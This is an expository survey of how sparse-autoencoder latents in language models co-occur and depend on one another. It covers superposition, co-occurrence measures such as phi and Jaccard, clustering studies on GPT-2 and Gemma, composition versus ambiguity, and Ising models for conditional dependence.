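# Dependencies among interpretable features active on the same token in language models

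## Features, latents and the ways they can depend on one another

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation vector, which later layers use in their computations. In GPT-2 large, an old OpenAI model still used in research, this vector has 1,280 entries at each of 36 layers. An entry rarely means anything on its own, so interpretability researchers, who try to explain what such networks compute, describe the whole vector as a mixture of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or the word being a surname.

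Features on the same token often depend on one another. For example, every token of Python is also a token of computer code, and a surname rarely appears in the middle of a calculation. Some of these dependencies simply reflect the text. Others may show how a network builds a complex meaning from simpler ones, and some are side effects of the tool researchers use to find features.

### Many features in one vector

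Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the account of this mixture that most later work assumes. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activation vectors. The vector for a token is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each scaled by its strength. An n-dimensional space fits only n directions at right angles to one another, but if the angles can be slightly off, the number that fit grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Superposition causes interference, in which one active feature looks like weak activity in every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. Interference stays low when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because few of them are then present at once.

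Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a very small network that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. The researchers thought it was very unclear how much of this carries over to full-size networks.

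There is also no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They leaned towards the third but conceded that it is slightly circular. The choice matters for dependence because, under the first definition, a blend of "cat" and "car" is as much a feature as "cat", and the two depend on each other by construction.

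### What a sparse autoencoder records

Since the directions are unknown, researchers have to estimate them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train to rebuild activation vectors from a few active units out of many thousands. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, approximated the activation vector by a weighted sum, which in slightly different letters reads

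x ≈ b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

Here x is the activation vector and b is a vector that is the same for every token. Each unit i adds its decoder direction dᵢ to the reconstruction, scaled by the unit's strength zᵢ on that token. An encoder computes the strengths by multiplying x − b by a matrix of weights, adding an offset for each unit and replacing negative results with zero. Most of the strengths are zero. Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model, with widths (total numbers of units) from 512 to 131,072. More recently, Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained an autoencoder with 20,480 units on GPT-2 large. On average, 64 of its units are active per token, and this average is known as L0.

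The units of the autoencoder are latents, which are worth distinguishing from features. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) reserves "feature" for a concept the model actually operates on and "latent" for a learned direction that may encode one. A latent can match a feature, but it can also blend several features or capture only part of one. Bricken and colleagues used "feature" for both, and took no position on whether models are composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. The statistics below describe latents, and each may or may not hold for features as well.

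In its basic form the autoencoder learns by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

where x̂ is the reconstruction and λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. The penalty goes through the latents one at a time and adds up their strengths. It contains no term in which two latents appear together, so it charges the same price for a pair that always fires together as for a pair that has never met. In Bayesian terms, a penalty of this kind corresponds to a prior belief about the latents, proportional to exp(−λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|). That expression factors into a separate piece for each latent, which is what independence means. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, trace the penalty to sparse coding, a method that neuroscientists devised for images on the assumption that independent components combine to create the data.

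The reconstruction error couples latents, because expanding the square produces terms of the form 2zᵢzⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ). When two latents have overlapping directions, the more one accounts for the shared part of x, the less is left for the other. But this coupling concerns geometry on a single token and doesn't measure how often two things occur together in text.

Trained latents depend on one another, even though the objective treats them as independent, because they reflect dependencies in the text. The sparsity penalty can also create dependencies. In absorption, for example, a specific latent takes over the direction of a general one, and the general latent then fails to fire where it should.

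### Kinds of dependence

We can treat each of two latents, A and B, as either on or off. (The threshold for "on" is a choice. Bolik and colleagues count any strength above zero, while *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) requires a strength above 1.) If the latents were independent, both would fire on a share P(A)·P(B) of all tokens. They co-occur above chance if the true share is larger, and below chance if it is smaller. In the extreme case of the latter, called exclusion, they never fire on the same token. A implies B if B fires whenever A does but sometimes fires without A. For example, a latent for Python should imply a latent for computer code.

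Latents A and B are conditionally dependent if they are still related once the states of the other latents are known. Two latents for kitchen words may tend to be active on the same tokens only because both are common in recipes. Among recipe tokens alone, knowing whether one is active may not help predict whether the other is.

Interaction concerns effects, where the other kinds of dependence concern frequencies. Let E be some quantity that the latents influence, such as the score that the model gives to a particular next word. The interaction of A and B is

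E(both) − E(A alone) − E(B alone) + E(neither)

If latent A alone raises the score by 2, B alone by 3, and both together by 9, their interaction is 9 − (2 + 3) = 4. Constant co-occurrence does not imply an interaction, and latents that co-occur only by chance can still interact strongly. A plain decoder sums the contributions of its latents, so it cannot represent interactions in the reconstruction. Some researchers have therefore built polynomial decoders with terms for products of latents.

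Links between different tokens, such as the correlations with earlier context that Lubana and colleagues measured, are a separate subject.

### Measuring co-occurrence

Suppose latent A fires on 500 of 10,000 tokens, latent B fires on 400, and both fire on 200. Then A fires alone on 300 tokens, B fires alone on 200, and neither fires on 9,300. If A and B fired independently, we would expect both to fire on 500 × 400 / 10,000 = 20 tokens, so they fire together ten times as often as expected by chance. The table compares this pair with another, C and D. C fires on only 50 tokens, and D fires on 5,000, including all 50 of those. N is the total number of tokens, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tokens on which each latent fires, and n₁₂ is the number on which both fire.

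| Measure | Formula | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio to chance | N·n₁₂ / (n₁·n₂) | 10 | 2 |
| Jaccard index | n₁₂ / (n₁ + n₂ − n₁₂) | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Phi coefficient | (N·n₁₂ − n₁·n₂) / √(n₁(N − n₁)·n₂(N − n₂)) | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Mutual information | Σ p(s,t)·log₂[p(s,t) / (p(s)·p(t))] | 0.054 bits | 0.005 bits |
| P(second, given first) | n₁₂ / n₁ | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| P(first, given second) | n₁₂ / n₂ | 0.50 | 0.01 |

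The ratio to chance is easy to read but depends heavily on how rare the latents are. If two latents each fire once in 10,000 tokens and happen to fire on the same token, their ratio is 10,000, while the ratio for two latents that each fire on half of all tokens can't exceed 2. One remedy is to divide the logarithm of the ratio by −log P(both), which keeps the result between −1 and 1. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses this normalised pointwise mutual information as its main measure. For A and B it is 0.59.

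The Jaccard index divides the number of tokens on which both latents fire by the number on which at least one does. It does not correct for chance. Two unrelated latents that each fire on half of all tokens have an index of 0.33, higher than the 0.29 of A and B, which are strongly linked. The index is better suited to finding duplicates, because a value near 1 means that two latents fire on nearly the same tokens.

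Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two on-off variables, and it is zero under independence. Li and colleagues compared five measures and found that groups of latents formed with phi best matched the geometry of the decoder directions. They counted joint firing within blocks of 256 tokens, a much looser criterion than firing on the same token. One weakness of phi is that its possible range depends on how often the latents fire. If A and B never fired together, phi would be only −0.05. On Levinson's baseline autoencoder, the average absolute value of phi over some 209 million pairs was about 0.002. The average latent there fires on 0.3% of tokens, and two such latents that never fired together would have a phi of about −0.003. A tiny average is therefore expected for rare latents and does not prove that they are independent.

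Mutual information measures how much knowing whether one latent is on reduces uncertainty about whether the other is on. It is computed by summing over the four combinations of on and off, where s is the state of one latent and t is the state of the other. For A and B, the reduction is 0.054 bits out of the 0.24 bits of uncertainty about B. Mutual information is zero only when the latents are exactly independent. It is positive for both attraction and exclusion, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

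Exclusion is hard to detect with any measure because it requires a large sample. A and B would be expected to fire together on 20 tokens by chance, so a count of zero would be striking. For latents that fire on only 50 and 40 tokens, the number expected by chance is 0.2, so zero is the most likely count even if the two are independent.

### Implication and shared causes

C never fires without D, so C perfectly implies D. D is active on half of the text, so if C fired at random, the chance of all 50 of its tokens falling in that half would be about one in 10¹⁵. Yet Jaccard is 0.01 and phi is 0.07, so any search for strongly linked pairs would miss this one. The values are low because D fires far more often than C. For latents that fire on 50 and 5,000 tokens, 0.01 and 0.07 are the highest values the two measures can take.

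The conditional probabilities, 1.00 in one direction and 0.01 in the other, make the link clear. *Interpretable Embeddings* tried the larger of the two as an alternative measure. It equals the overlap coefficient in Li and colleagues' list, which is n₁₂ divided by the smaller of the two counts. This measure detects implication, but it also gives high values to any pair in which one latent fires on nearly every token. A latent that is active on 95% of tokens scores about 0.95 with every other latent. This may partly explain why *Interpretable Embeddings* found more pairs with high values on this measure than on the normalised one, which made it harder to choose a threshold. A sound test for implication therefore compares P(D, given C) with the base rate P(D), here 1.00 against 0.50, and records which latent implies the other.

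*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026), which studies autoencoders on the image models CLIP and DINO, uses both kinds of measure. It builds hierarchies from conditional co-activation, then uses the Jaccard index to look for redundant latents within them. On CLIP, about 1,700 latents had an index above 0.5 with their closest sibling.

The figures in the table are not enough to tell whether a link is direct. Suppose a latent R fires on 1,000 of the 10,000 tokens, all from recipes, and A and B fire only on these tokens. A fires on half of them and B on 40%. If A and B were independent within this set, they would fire together on 0.5 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 200 tokens, which is exactly the number observed. A and B would then still fire together ten times as often as chance predicts across all tokens, but they would be independent given R. The same counts are also compatible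 with a direct link between A and B and no R, so deciding between the two explanations requires data on the other latents.

### Two meanings of composition

Dependence is interesting partly because it might show composition, where a model represents a complex meaning using reusable parts. The word "composition" covers two rather different ideas.

In the simpler case, the parts add up. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) explains this with coloured shapes, an example borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. With four colours and four shapes, a local code has one unit for each of the sixteen coloured shapes. A compositional code has one unit for each colour and one for each shape, eight in all, and represents a red circle by switching on "red" and "circle". A dense code gives each coloured shape its own pattern over four units, as four bits can number sixteen things, and the individual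 units have no meaning of their own.

Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same space. A set of m on-off units can represent m features that combine freely, or exponentially many items that never combine. A representation can use both because real features combine only to a limited degree. They are usually absent, and many exclude one another, so the combinations that never occur leave space to store something else. Exclusion is a form of dependence, so dependence between features helps make superposition possible.

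He also warns that being able to read a part from the units is not enough to show that the network uses it as a part. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from the units, would find "red" in the local code, although that code has no unit for red.

Adding feature vectors does not record how the features are related. The compositional code activates the units "red", "blue", "circle" and "square" for a red circle with a blue square, and the same four units for a blue circle with a red square. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a duck perched on a capybara, which as a sum of two vectors is identical to a capybara perched on a duck.

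The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had made this point against neural networks in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Suppose a network represents the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally by a set of features such as "John as agent", "loves" and "Mary as patient". The same set fits the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. One could add a feature for each complete relation, but the number of features would then approach the number of sentences in the language. Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded real constituency, in which a complex symbol literally contains its parts, as "John loves Mary" contains "Mary". They distinguished this from implication. If being a cup implies having a handle, that is a relation between two predicates, and it does not make "has a handle" part of the symbol for "cup". Likewise, a perfect implication between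 two latents is no evidence that one is built from the other.

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) splits a structure into roles and the fillers that occupy them, and represents each as a vector. He binds a filler f to a role r by their tensor product f ⊗ r, the grid of products of every entry of f with every entry of r. The whole structure is the sum of its bound pairs. For example, the string "aba" becomes a ⊗ r₁ + b ⊗ r₂ + a ⊗ r₃, where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the roles of first, second and third position.

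Suppose duck is (1, 0) and capybara is (0, 1), and the roles "top" and "bottom" are also (1, 0) and (0, 1). The plain sum of the animals is (1, 1) whichever is on top. With binding, duck-on-top plus capybara-at-the-bottom gives a two-by-two grid with ones on the main diagonal, and swapping the animals moves the ones to the other diagonal. But if fillers and roles each had 1,280 entries, as in GPT-2 large, the grid would have about 1.6 million. Practical schemes therefore compress the grid and accept some error in reading it back. Wattenberg and Viégas gathered mixed evidence on whether trained networks do anything of this kind.

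In a compositional code, complex meanings are sums of reusable parts, so the latents active for "yellow shovel" should be close to the union of those for "yellow" and those for "shovel". Bolik and colleagues call this property union consistency. The same "yellow" latents should also be active for a yellow car, and the latents' effects on the model's output should add. A compositional code may still show very little dependence between its latents, because parts that combine freely occur together about as often as chance predicts. In a local code, a latent would fire only for yellow shovels, while the general latents for "yellow" and "shovel" would contribute little or stay off.

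Evidence for binding has to come from inputs with the same parts in different arrangements. If the vectors encode binding, they should differ between arrangements in a way that is consistent across many fillers and makes it possible to recover which filler has which role.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder can fit activations well even when they contain bound features, because a sum of bound pairs is still a sum. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a simpler form of binding, r = Ax + By, in which two fixed matrices A and B mark the roles of the vectors x and y. They note that this resembles what the attention layers of a language model do. A sparse autoencoder trained on such vectors would probably find two latents for every feature, one for each role, and nothing in its output would mark them as the same concept. With tensor products, m features yield up to m² potential latents, many of them too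 rare to be learned from any realistic amount of text. To test for the matrix form, Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for a single linear transformation that maps many latents onto their apparent duplicates.

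## Counts of which latents fire together in ordinary text

The simplest way to look for dependence is to run a model on ordinary text and count which latents fire on the same token. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024) made an early systematic count of this kind in *Compositionality and Ambiguity*. They wanted to know how independently latents fire, and whether researchers can interpret a latent without looking at the others that fire with it.

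### From counts to clusters

They studied GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. For layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, they used seven published autoencoders. The narrowest has 768 latents, as many as the activation vector has entries, and each of the others is twice as wide as the one before, up to 49,152. For Gemma, they used autoencoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection at four layers.

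They first recorded how strongly each latent fired on each token, using about two million tokens for GPT-2 Small. On that model they counted a latent as active only above a strength of 1.5, to reduce noise. They then counted how often each pair of latents was active together and converted the counts to Jaccard indices, because otherwise the few latents that fire on very many tokens would seem strongly linked to almost every other latent.

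The index stays low when a rare latent implies a much more common one, so the method is better at finding links between latents of similar frequency and tends to miss those between a broad category and its narrow members.

The researchers then treated the latents as points in a graph, with each link between two points weighted by their Jaccard index. At first, a very large number of weak links connected nearly all the latents. The researchers removed the weakest links, searching for the cut-off at which the largest connected group had no more than 200 latents. This left many isolated latents and a number of groups of two or more, which they call clusters. In Gemma, so many latents fire together on the marker at the start of every text that the cut-off became very high, so the researchers ignored such markers.

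Finally, they collected texts that activate each cluster and plotted how strongly its latents fired, using principal component analysis, which projects data onto the few directions along which it varies most. They interpreted each cluster by looking at which texts landed in which part of the plot.

### How many latents stand alone

Clarke and colleagues compared how often each pair of latents fired together with the rate expected if the two fired independently, p(i)·p(j). The observed rates were more spread out than the expected ones, with many pairs firing together less often than expected and some more often. After pruning, most latents were isolated and a small fraction belonged to clusters. In wider autoencoders, fewer pairs exceeded the expected rate and the clusters were smaller. The share of latents in clusters also fell as width increased, then levelled off.

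The pruned graph doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that most latents are independent. A latent is isolated if all its links fall below the cut-off, which was used to keep clusters small enough to study, not to test whether a link exceeds chance. Isolated latents may still depend weakly on many others, or fire only when a much more common latent does.

The trend with width is also partly arithmetic. The number of active latents levels off at around 30 per token, so each time the width doubles, the average latent fires half as often, and the average pair should fire together a quarter as often even if all latents are independent. If 30 of 24,576 equally common latents are active on each token, a given pair should fire together by chance on about three of the two million tokens. At a width of 49,152, the expected number is below one. The fall in the number of pairs that fire together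 more often than expected is better evidence, because that comparison accounts for how often each latent fires. Cluster sizes are harder to compare across widths, since the limit of 200 latents is a quarter of the narrowest autoencoder and 0.4% of the widest.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that a narrow autoencoder has room only for general latents, such as "red" and "circle", and has to combine them, while a wider one can include a latent for "red circle". If so, many of the clusters would reflect the autoencoder's size rather than properties of the network.

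### Weekdays, quantities and positions

The most convincing example of composition comes from layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, where a cluster of eight latents fires on days of the week. Seven of them stand for one day each, and the eighth is linked to all seven. GPT-2's vocabulary has separate tokens for "Monday" with and without a space before it. The Monday latent fires without the eighth latent when there is a space, and the two fire about equally strongly when there isn't. The eight latents thus cover fourteen combinations of day and spacing, as a compositional code should.

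On its own, the hub looks like a second latent for Tuesday, since it is mainly active on that word. Its connection with the missing space only appears when we look at the whole cluster. (In the plot, the days also form a ring in calendar order.)

However, the months have a cluster of the same shape, with its own hub that also marks a missing space, so the weekday hub is not a general sign for a missing space. In a fully compositional code, a single latent would mark missing spaces for weekdays, months and all other words. Clarke mentioned in a comment on a related post that when the hub and a day latent fire together, each has roughly half the strength that the day latent has when it fires alone. The hub seems to take over part of the representation of the day, in addition to marking the missing space.

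Clarke and colleagues found other hubs in layer 0. One separates "ise" from "ize" spellings, another separates words ending in "ist" from those ending in "ism", and a third separates "German" from "Germans". These hubs are good evidence that the autoencoder describes vocabulary with reusable parts. But they all distinguish closely related words at the very start of the network, so they provide little evidence about how the model builds up the meaning of a phrase.

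A cluster in layer 12 of Gemma comes closer to that. Its latents fire on the word "of" after an expression of quantity, so the differences between them come from the context rather than the token. The hub fires in all of these cases, and when it fires alone it corresponds to "one of". The table shows what the other latents add.

| Latents active with the hub | Typical wording |
|---|---|
| none | one of our packages |
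| "one of n" | one of five members |
| "some of" | some of the youngsters |
| "all of" | all of them |
| "one of n" and "all of" | each of the four datasets |
| "some of" and "all of", the first stronger | many of |
| "some of" and "all of", the second stronger | almost all of |

The last two rows are the most interesting, because the same two latents are active in both. As the quantity increases, "some of" becomes weaker and "all of" becomes stronger, with "most of" in between. The meaning of the mixture is therefore predictable from the meanings of the two latents and their relative strengths. (The grouping code in the appendix puts "many of", "most of" and "almost all of" into one category, though, so that grouping cannot establish their order.)

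This mixture looks more like a point between the two ends of a scale, since "most of the power grid" is not all of it, whereas a red circle is both red and a circle. The network may represent one graded quantity, with one latent covering the lower end and another the upper end. The mixing also seems to depend on the autoencoder. This cluster was found in an autoencoder with an L0 of about 80. In another autoencoder of the same width on the same layer, with an L0 of 22, a similar cluster kept the categories much more distinct. The network was the same, so the difference must come from the autoencoder.

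A similar doubt applies to a cluster that tracks position. In layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, five latents fire on the string of characters at the end of a social media link, as in twitter.com/e2zNEIdX. One fires mainly on lower-case letters, while the others fire in different sections of the string. The plot separates characters by their distance from the start, so the five latents seem to distinguish about ten positions. But Clarke and colleagues point out that a larger autoencoder might have a separate latent for each position, in which case the cluster "may not reflect composition in the underlying LM at all". They propose training classifiers to predict position from the latents and from the model's own activations, then comparing their accuracy.

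Some clusters are also incomplete. In layer 0 of Gemma, one cluster covers the number words from "two" to "ten" but leaves out "one". The researchers trained a linear probe for number words and found that the latent for "one" was among the latents in that layer most similar to the probe's direction, but it rarely fires together with the others. They suspect absorption is the cause. Similarly, the month cluster leaves out May, which has its own isolated latent. Clusters are therefore not a reliable way to list everything the network represents about a topic.

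Not every ordered set of words has a different combination of latents for each word. In the number cluster, two latents activate more strongly as the number gets larger. In a layer 21 cluster for ordinal words, the lower ordinals have fairly specific latents, but from about "fifth" onwards the words differ mostly in how strongly they activate the same latents.

### Words with more than one reading

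Clarke and colleagues attribute a second group of clusters to ambiguity. Their main example is the word "how" in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Some latents fire when it expresses degree ("how difficult this issue is"), others when it expresses manner ("how doctors can ethically use" something), and another when it opens a question ("How did you guys meet?"). Texts where the use is clear lie at the edges of the plot. The texts between them split their activity over several latents. One example is "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement.

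The researchers interpret this as uncertainty. If the context leaves two meanings open, the latents for both are active, and their strengths could show how much weight the model gives to each. That would be useful for checking, for instance, whether a model represents more than one meaning of an instruction.

The evidence for this reading is thin, because it comes from looking at example sentences. A stronger test would check whether the model's predictions for the next words are also divided between the two meanings. Some of the sentences may not be ambiguous. The researchers' examples for the question latent include "How bad is his rampage" and "How important are early", which are clearly both questions and about degree. If the degree latent also fires there, both latents apply, and this is a case of composition.

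Another cluster, in layer 12 of Gemma, fires on possessives. Its plot is roughly a triangle, with objects ("the lattice's threshold") at one corner, specific people and groups ("Fisher's exact test") at another, and people in general ("the sellers' promise") at the third. Along each side, one latent's activation falls about as fast as the next one's rises. The researchers again attribute this to ambiguity.

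Another explanation for one of the corners is that the latents may be tracking spelling as well as the type of owner. All eight phrases the paper lists for people in general have an apostrophe without a following "s", and two of them are about people called Jones and Majors. All seven phrases for specific people have the "s".

### Telling composition from ambiguity

Counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose two latents each fire on 1,000 of 100,000 tokens and fire together on 100, ten times the number expected by chance. The 100 tokens may be like red circles, where both descriptions apply. They may be ambiguous words, where only one description is correct but the context doesn't settle which. Or they may lie in the middle of a scale, where neither description fits exactly. The counts are the same in all three cases, so any measure calculated from them is the same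 too.

The strengths of the latents also don't show whether a cluster is a case of ambiguity or composition. In the possessive cluster, one latent weakens as another strengthens, and the latents for "some of" and "all of" trade off in much the same way. Clarke and colleagues call the first case ambiguity and the second composition, based on how they understand the phrases.

In the comments under the same post, Clarke suggested that the shape of the graph might help distinguish composition from ambiguity. Compositional clusters seemed to have a hub and spokes, whereas in ambiguous clusters nearly every latent was linked to every other. This makes some sense, because a modifier such as a missing space can occur with any day of the week, but a token can't be both Monday and Tuesday. The days should therefore link to the modifier but not to one another. With an ambiguous word, any two of its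 meanings may be hard to tell apart, which would link them all.

Clarke presented this as an idea to explore and gave a counterexample, the cluster for positions in a link, which looks compositional but has no hub. Layer 18 of Gemma has a counterpart to the "of" cluster. Its graph is somewhat less hub-like and its composition is also less clear, which fits the idea but is only one more case.

Using the shape has two further problems. First, a hub can result from simple implication. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes "feature families" of one frequently active parent latent and several rarer children, in autoencoders trained on representations of whole scientific papers. The parent is a broader concept that its children share. A latent for fruit linked to latents for apples and pears would have this shape without any composition. Second, the shape depends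 on the cut-off. The "some of" and "all of" latents do fire together on "most of", so a lower cut-off could add a line between those two spokes.

Changing the autoencoder's width might be another test. Clarke and colleagues expect clusters based on composition to become rarer in wide autoencoders, because combinations get their own latents. They think clusters based on ambiguity might grow, because more meanings get latents. But they note that a very wide autoencoder could also have separate latents for the ambiguous combinations, so the prediction is uncertain.

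A more direct approach is to test whether a mixture contains information that its parts do not. Levinson (2026) tried this in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* on Gemma-2-9B, a larger relative of the model above. He looked for groups of latents whose combined output fills a simplex, which is a triangle generalized to any number of dimensions. Each corner stands for one alternative, and a point inside stands for a mixture, with coordinates such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 that add up to one. A model that tracks the probabilities of several possibilities might well store them this way. But the same shape could also result from what Levinson calls tiling, in which each latent covers a different region of one shared variable and there is no real mixture.

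To distinguish between the two, he used the coordinates to predict the scores the model gave to 50 possible next tokens, and compared the result with the best prediction from any single latent in the group. If the latents were tiling, the best one should predict just as well as the coordinates. Of 13 candidate groups, the coordinates beat the best latent in 3 on texts near the corners and in 4 on texts in the interior. Two groups passed both tests, so 5 passed at least one. None of the three groups of randomly chosen latents passed either test.

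The other eight groups had a suitable shape but no measurable advantage over a single latent. A triangular plot like the one for possessives is therefore weak evidence of a mixture. An advantage over a single latent is not conclusive either, because the coordinates draw on all the latents in a group and pooling them could be enough to produce it. Levinson raises this possibility for one of his strongest groups, which has 26 latents and no clear interpretation.

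He also pushed the model's activations towards particular corners and had another model judge whether the text changed accordingly. The highest score, 0.42 out of 1, went to a group that seems to represent grammatical person. The random groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36, about the same as most of the real ones. Levinson describes his evidence as correlational or weakly causal. His groups come from the decoder directions, not from counts, so the results don't directly confirm or refute the clusters described above.

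### Counts over longer stretches of text

Li and colleagues counted joint firing within blocks of 256 tokens rather than on single tokens. They used 50,000 documents and an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They put latents with similar firing patterns into a few large groups, which they call lobes by analogy with the brain. With two lobes, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers. The lobe for code and mathematics appeared with all five of the measures they compared.

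They then tested whether latents in the same lobe also have similar decoder directions, which had not been used to form the lobes. The lobes matched groups based on the directions alone more closely than shuffled labels did, by 954 standard deviations. A classifier trained to predict a latent's lobe from its direction did better than one given random directions, by 74 standard deviations.

Those numbers rule out coincidence, but they don't measure how close the match is, because with 16,000 latents even a modest relationship is many standard deviations from zero. Li and colleagues say they have not explained why the structure forms. The lobes are evidence about topics, and only indirectly about how features combine on a token, because a block can hold several paragraphs and two latents can belong to the same lobe without ever firing on the same token. For example, a latent for brackets and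 one for variable names would both be active in most blocks of code.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, applied counts on a larger scale to find out what a model would learn from a preference dataset, in which each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected answer. Single latents were often too narrow to describe a whole behaviour, so they worked with groups. Their autoencoder has about 65,000 latents and was trained on activations from a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that they had fine-tuned. They recorded whether each latent fired on each sample, calculated the mutual information for every pair, and divided it by the geometric mean of the two latents' entropies. They kept the top 1% of pairs as links and used the Leiden algorithm to find densely connected communities. After they dropped communities with fewer than four latents, 814 clusters remained,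 one of which covers discussions of Judaism and Christianity.

The number 814 depends on these choices. Keeping the top 1% of pairs produces links even if all the latents are independent. With 65,000 latents there are over two billion pairs, so the graph has more than 20 million links, or about 650 per latent. Clarke and colleagues pruned until no connected group exceeded 200 latents, so the two sets of clusters are not comparable. Some links could in principle join latents that fire together less often than chance, but this matters little for rare latents. Two latents that each fire on 10% of samples and never together have a normalised value of only 0.03.

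Bhalla and colleagues measured how much more often the latents in each cluster fired on preferred answers than on rejected ones, and used this to predict how the model's answers would change after training on the data. The predictions closely matched the observed changes, with an R² of 0.9, so the clusters capture regularities in text that training passes on to the model. The network may not treat each cluster as a unit, however, because the same prediction could work if each latent changed separately.

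### Cause, direction and use

Many of these regularities would exist without any language model. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* uses co-occurrence to discover correlations in collections of documents. To check a pair of latents, the researchers give each one a new description, have a language model judge which documents have the property described, and recalculate the normalised pointwise mutual information from those judgements. Most of the 100 randomly chosen pairs scored low in this check, as expected, so a high score is a sign of a real correlation in the documents. Such correlations are useful to someone studying a dataset, but for someone studying the network, a strong link may only show what people tend to write about together.

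Counts also don't establish causation or its direction, even when one latent fires only when another does. Two latents of the same autoencoder can't cause each other to fire on the same token, because a standard encoder computes both at once from the same activation vector, and the autoencoder is not part of the network. Any common cause must come earlier, in the text or in previous layers, and any joint effect must come later.

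To learn whether the network uses a group of latents together, researchers have to change the group and observe the effect. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) grouped latents by their correlations across neighbouring layers of Gemma-2-2B, much as in a counting study, then switched off some groups and amplified others. When they replaced the group for China with the one for Nigeria, the model answered a question about China's capital with "Abuja".

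## Statistical tests that separate direct links from shared causes

Two latents can fire together far more often than chance only because both respond to the same context, as in the earlier recipe example. Suppose feature C marks a context, such as legal text, and is on for 10% of tokens. Latents A and B each fire with probability 0.5 when C is on and 0.01 when it is off. Given whether C is on, A and B fire independently. The table gives the expected counts for 10,000 tokens.

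| | Tokens | A fires | B fires | Both fire | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C on | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| C off | 9,000 | 90 | 90 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| All tokens | 10,000 | 590 | 590 | 250.9 | 34.8 |

Over the whole text, A and B fire together 7.2 times as often as they would by chance, and their phi coefficient is 0.39, which is high for latents. But within legal text, and within the rest of the text, they fire together exactly as often as they would by chance. Conditioning on C, which means comparing only tokens on which C has the same state, removes the dependence completely.

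This works only if the autoencoder has a latent for C. If it has none, A and B will look directly linked however much text we collect. A latent that tracks C imperfectly is not enough either. Suppose it fires on 800 of the 1,000 legal tokens and nowhere else. On the 9,200 tokens where it doesn't fire, A and B still fire together about 51 times, but we would expect 4 if they were independent.

### The Ising model

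An autoencoder has thousands of latents, so we can't sort tokens by the states of all the others, because almost every combination would turn up once at most. A statistical model can fill the gap. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, a separate study from the one on preference data, used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It sets sᵢ to +1 if latent i is on and −1 if it is off, and gives each pattern of states s the probability

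p(s) = (1/Z) · exp( Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ )

The field hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if the two latents tend to be in the same state, and negative if they tend to be in opposite states. This distribution has the highest entropy of all those with the same firing rates and pairwise co-firing rates, so it adds as few assumptions as possible.

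With all other latents held fixed, switching latent j on adds 4Jᵢⱼ to the log-odds that latent i is on. In the legal example, C raises the odds of A from 1:99 to 1:1, a factor of 99, so the coupling between A and C is ln(99)/4, or 1.15. The coupling between B and C is the same, and the one between A and B is zero. If we fit the model to A and B alone, their coupling becomes 0.75.

If the coupling between latents A and B is zero, they are conditionally independent, because no term in the exponent contains both. With the other states fixed, the probability is then a factor that depends on A times a factor that depends on B. A non-zero coupling means that the two remain dependent. Both statements assume that the formula fits the data, which requires every pattern of states to be possible. A perfect implication does not meet this requirement because it rules out a pattern, such as Python without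 computer code.

For variables with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, a simpler method is to invert the covariance matrix. A zero in the inverse means that two variables are conditionally independent. Bhalla and colleagues reject this method because the strengths of latents are far from Gaussian, being mostly zero and never negative. But *Structure estimation for discrete graphical models* (2012) proved that a version of the method works for discrete variables, which are also not Gaussian, if the graph of direct links is a tree, meaning that it has no loops. The legal example is a tree, with A and B each linked only to C, and the entry for A and B in the inverse covariance matrix is zero.

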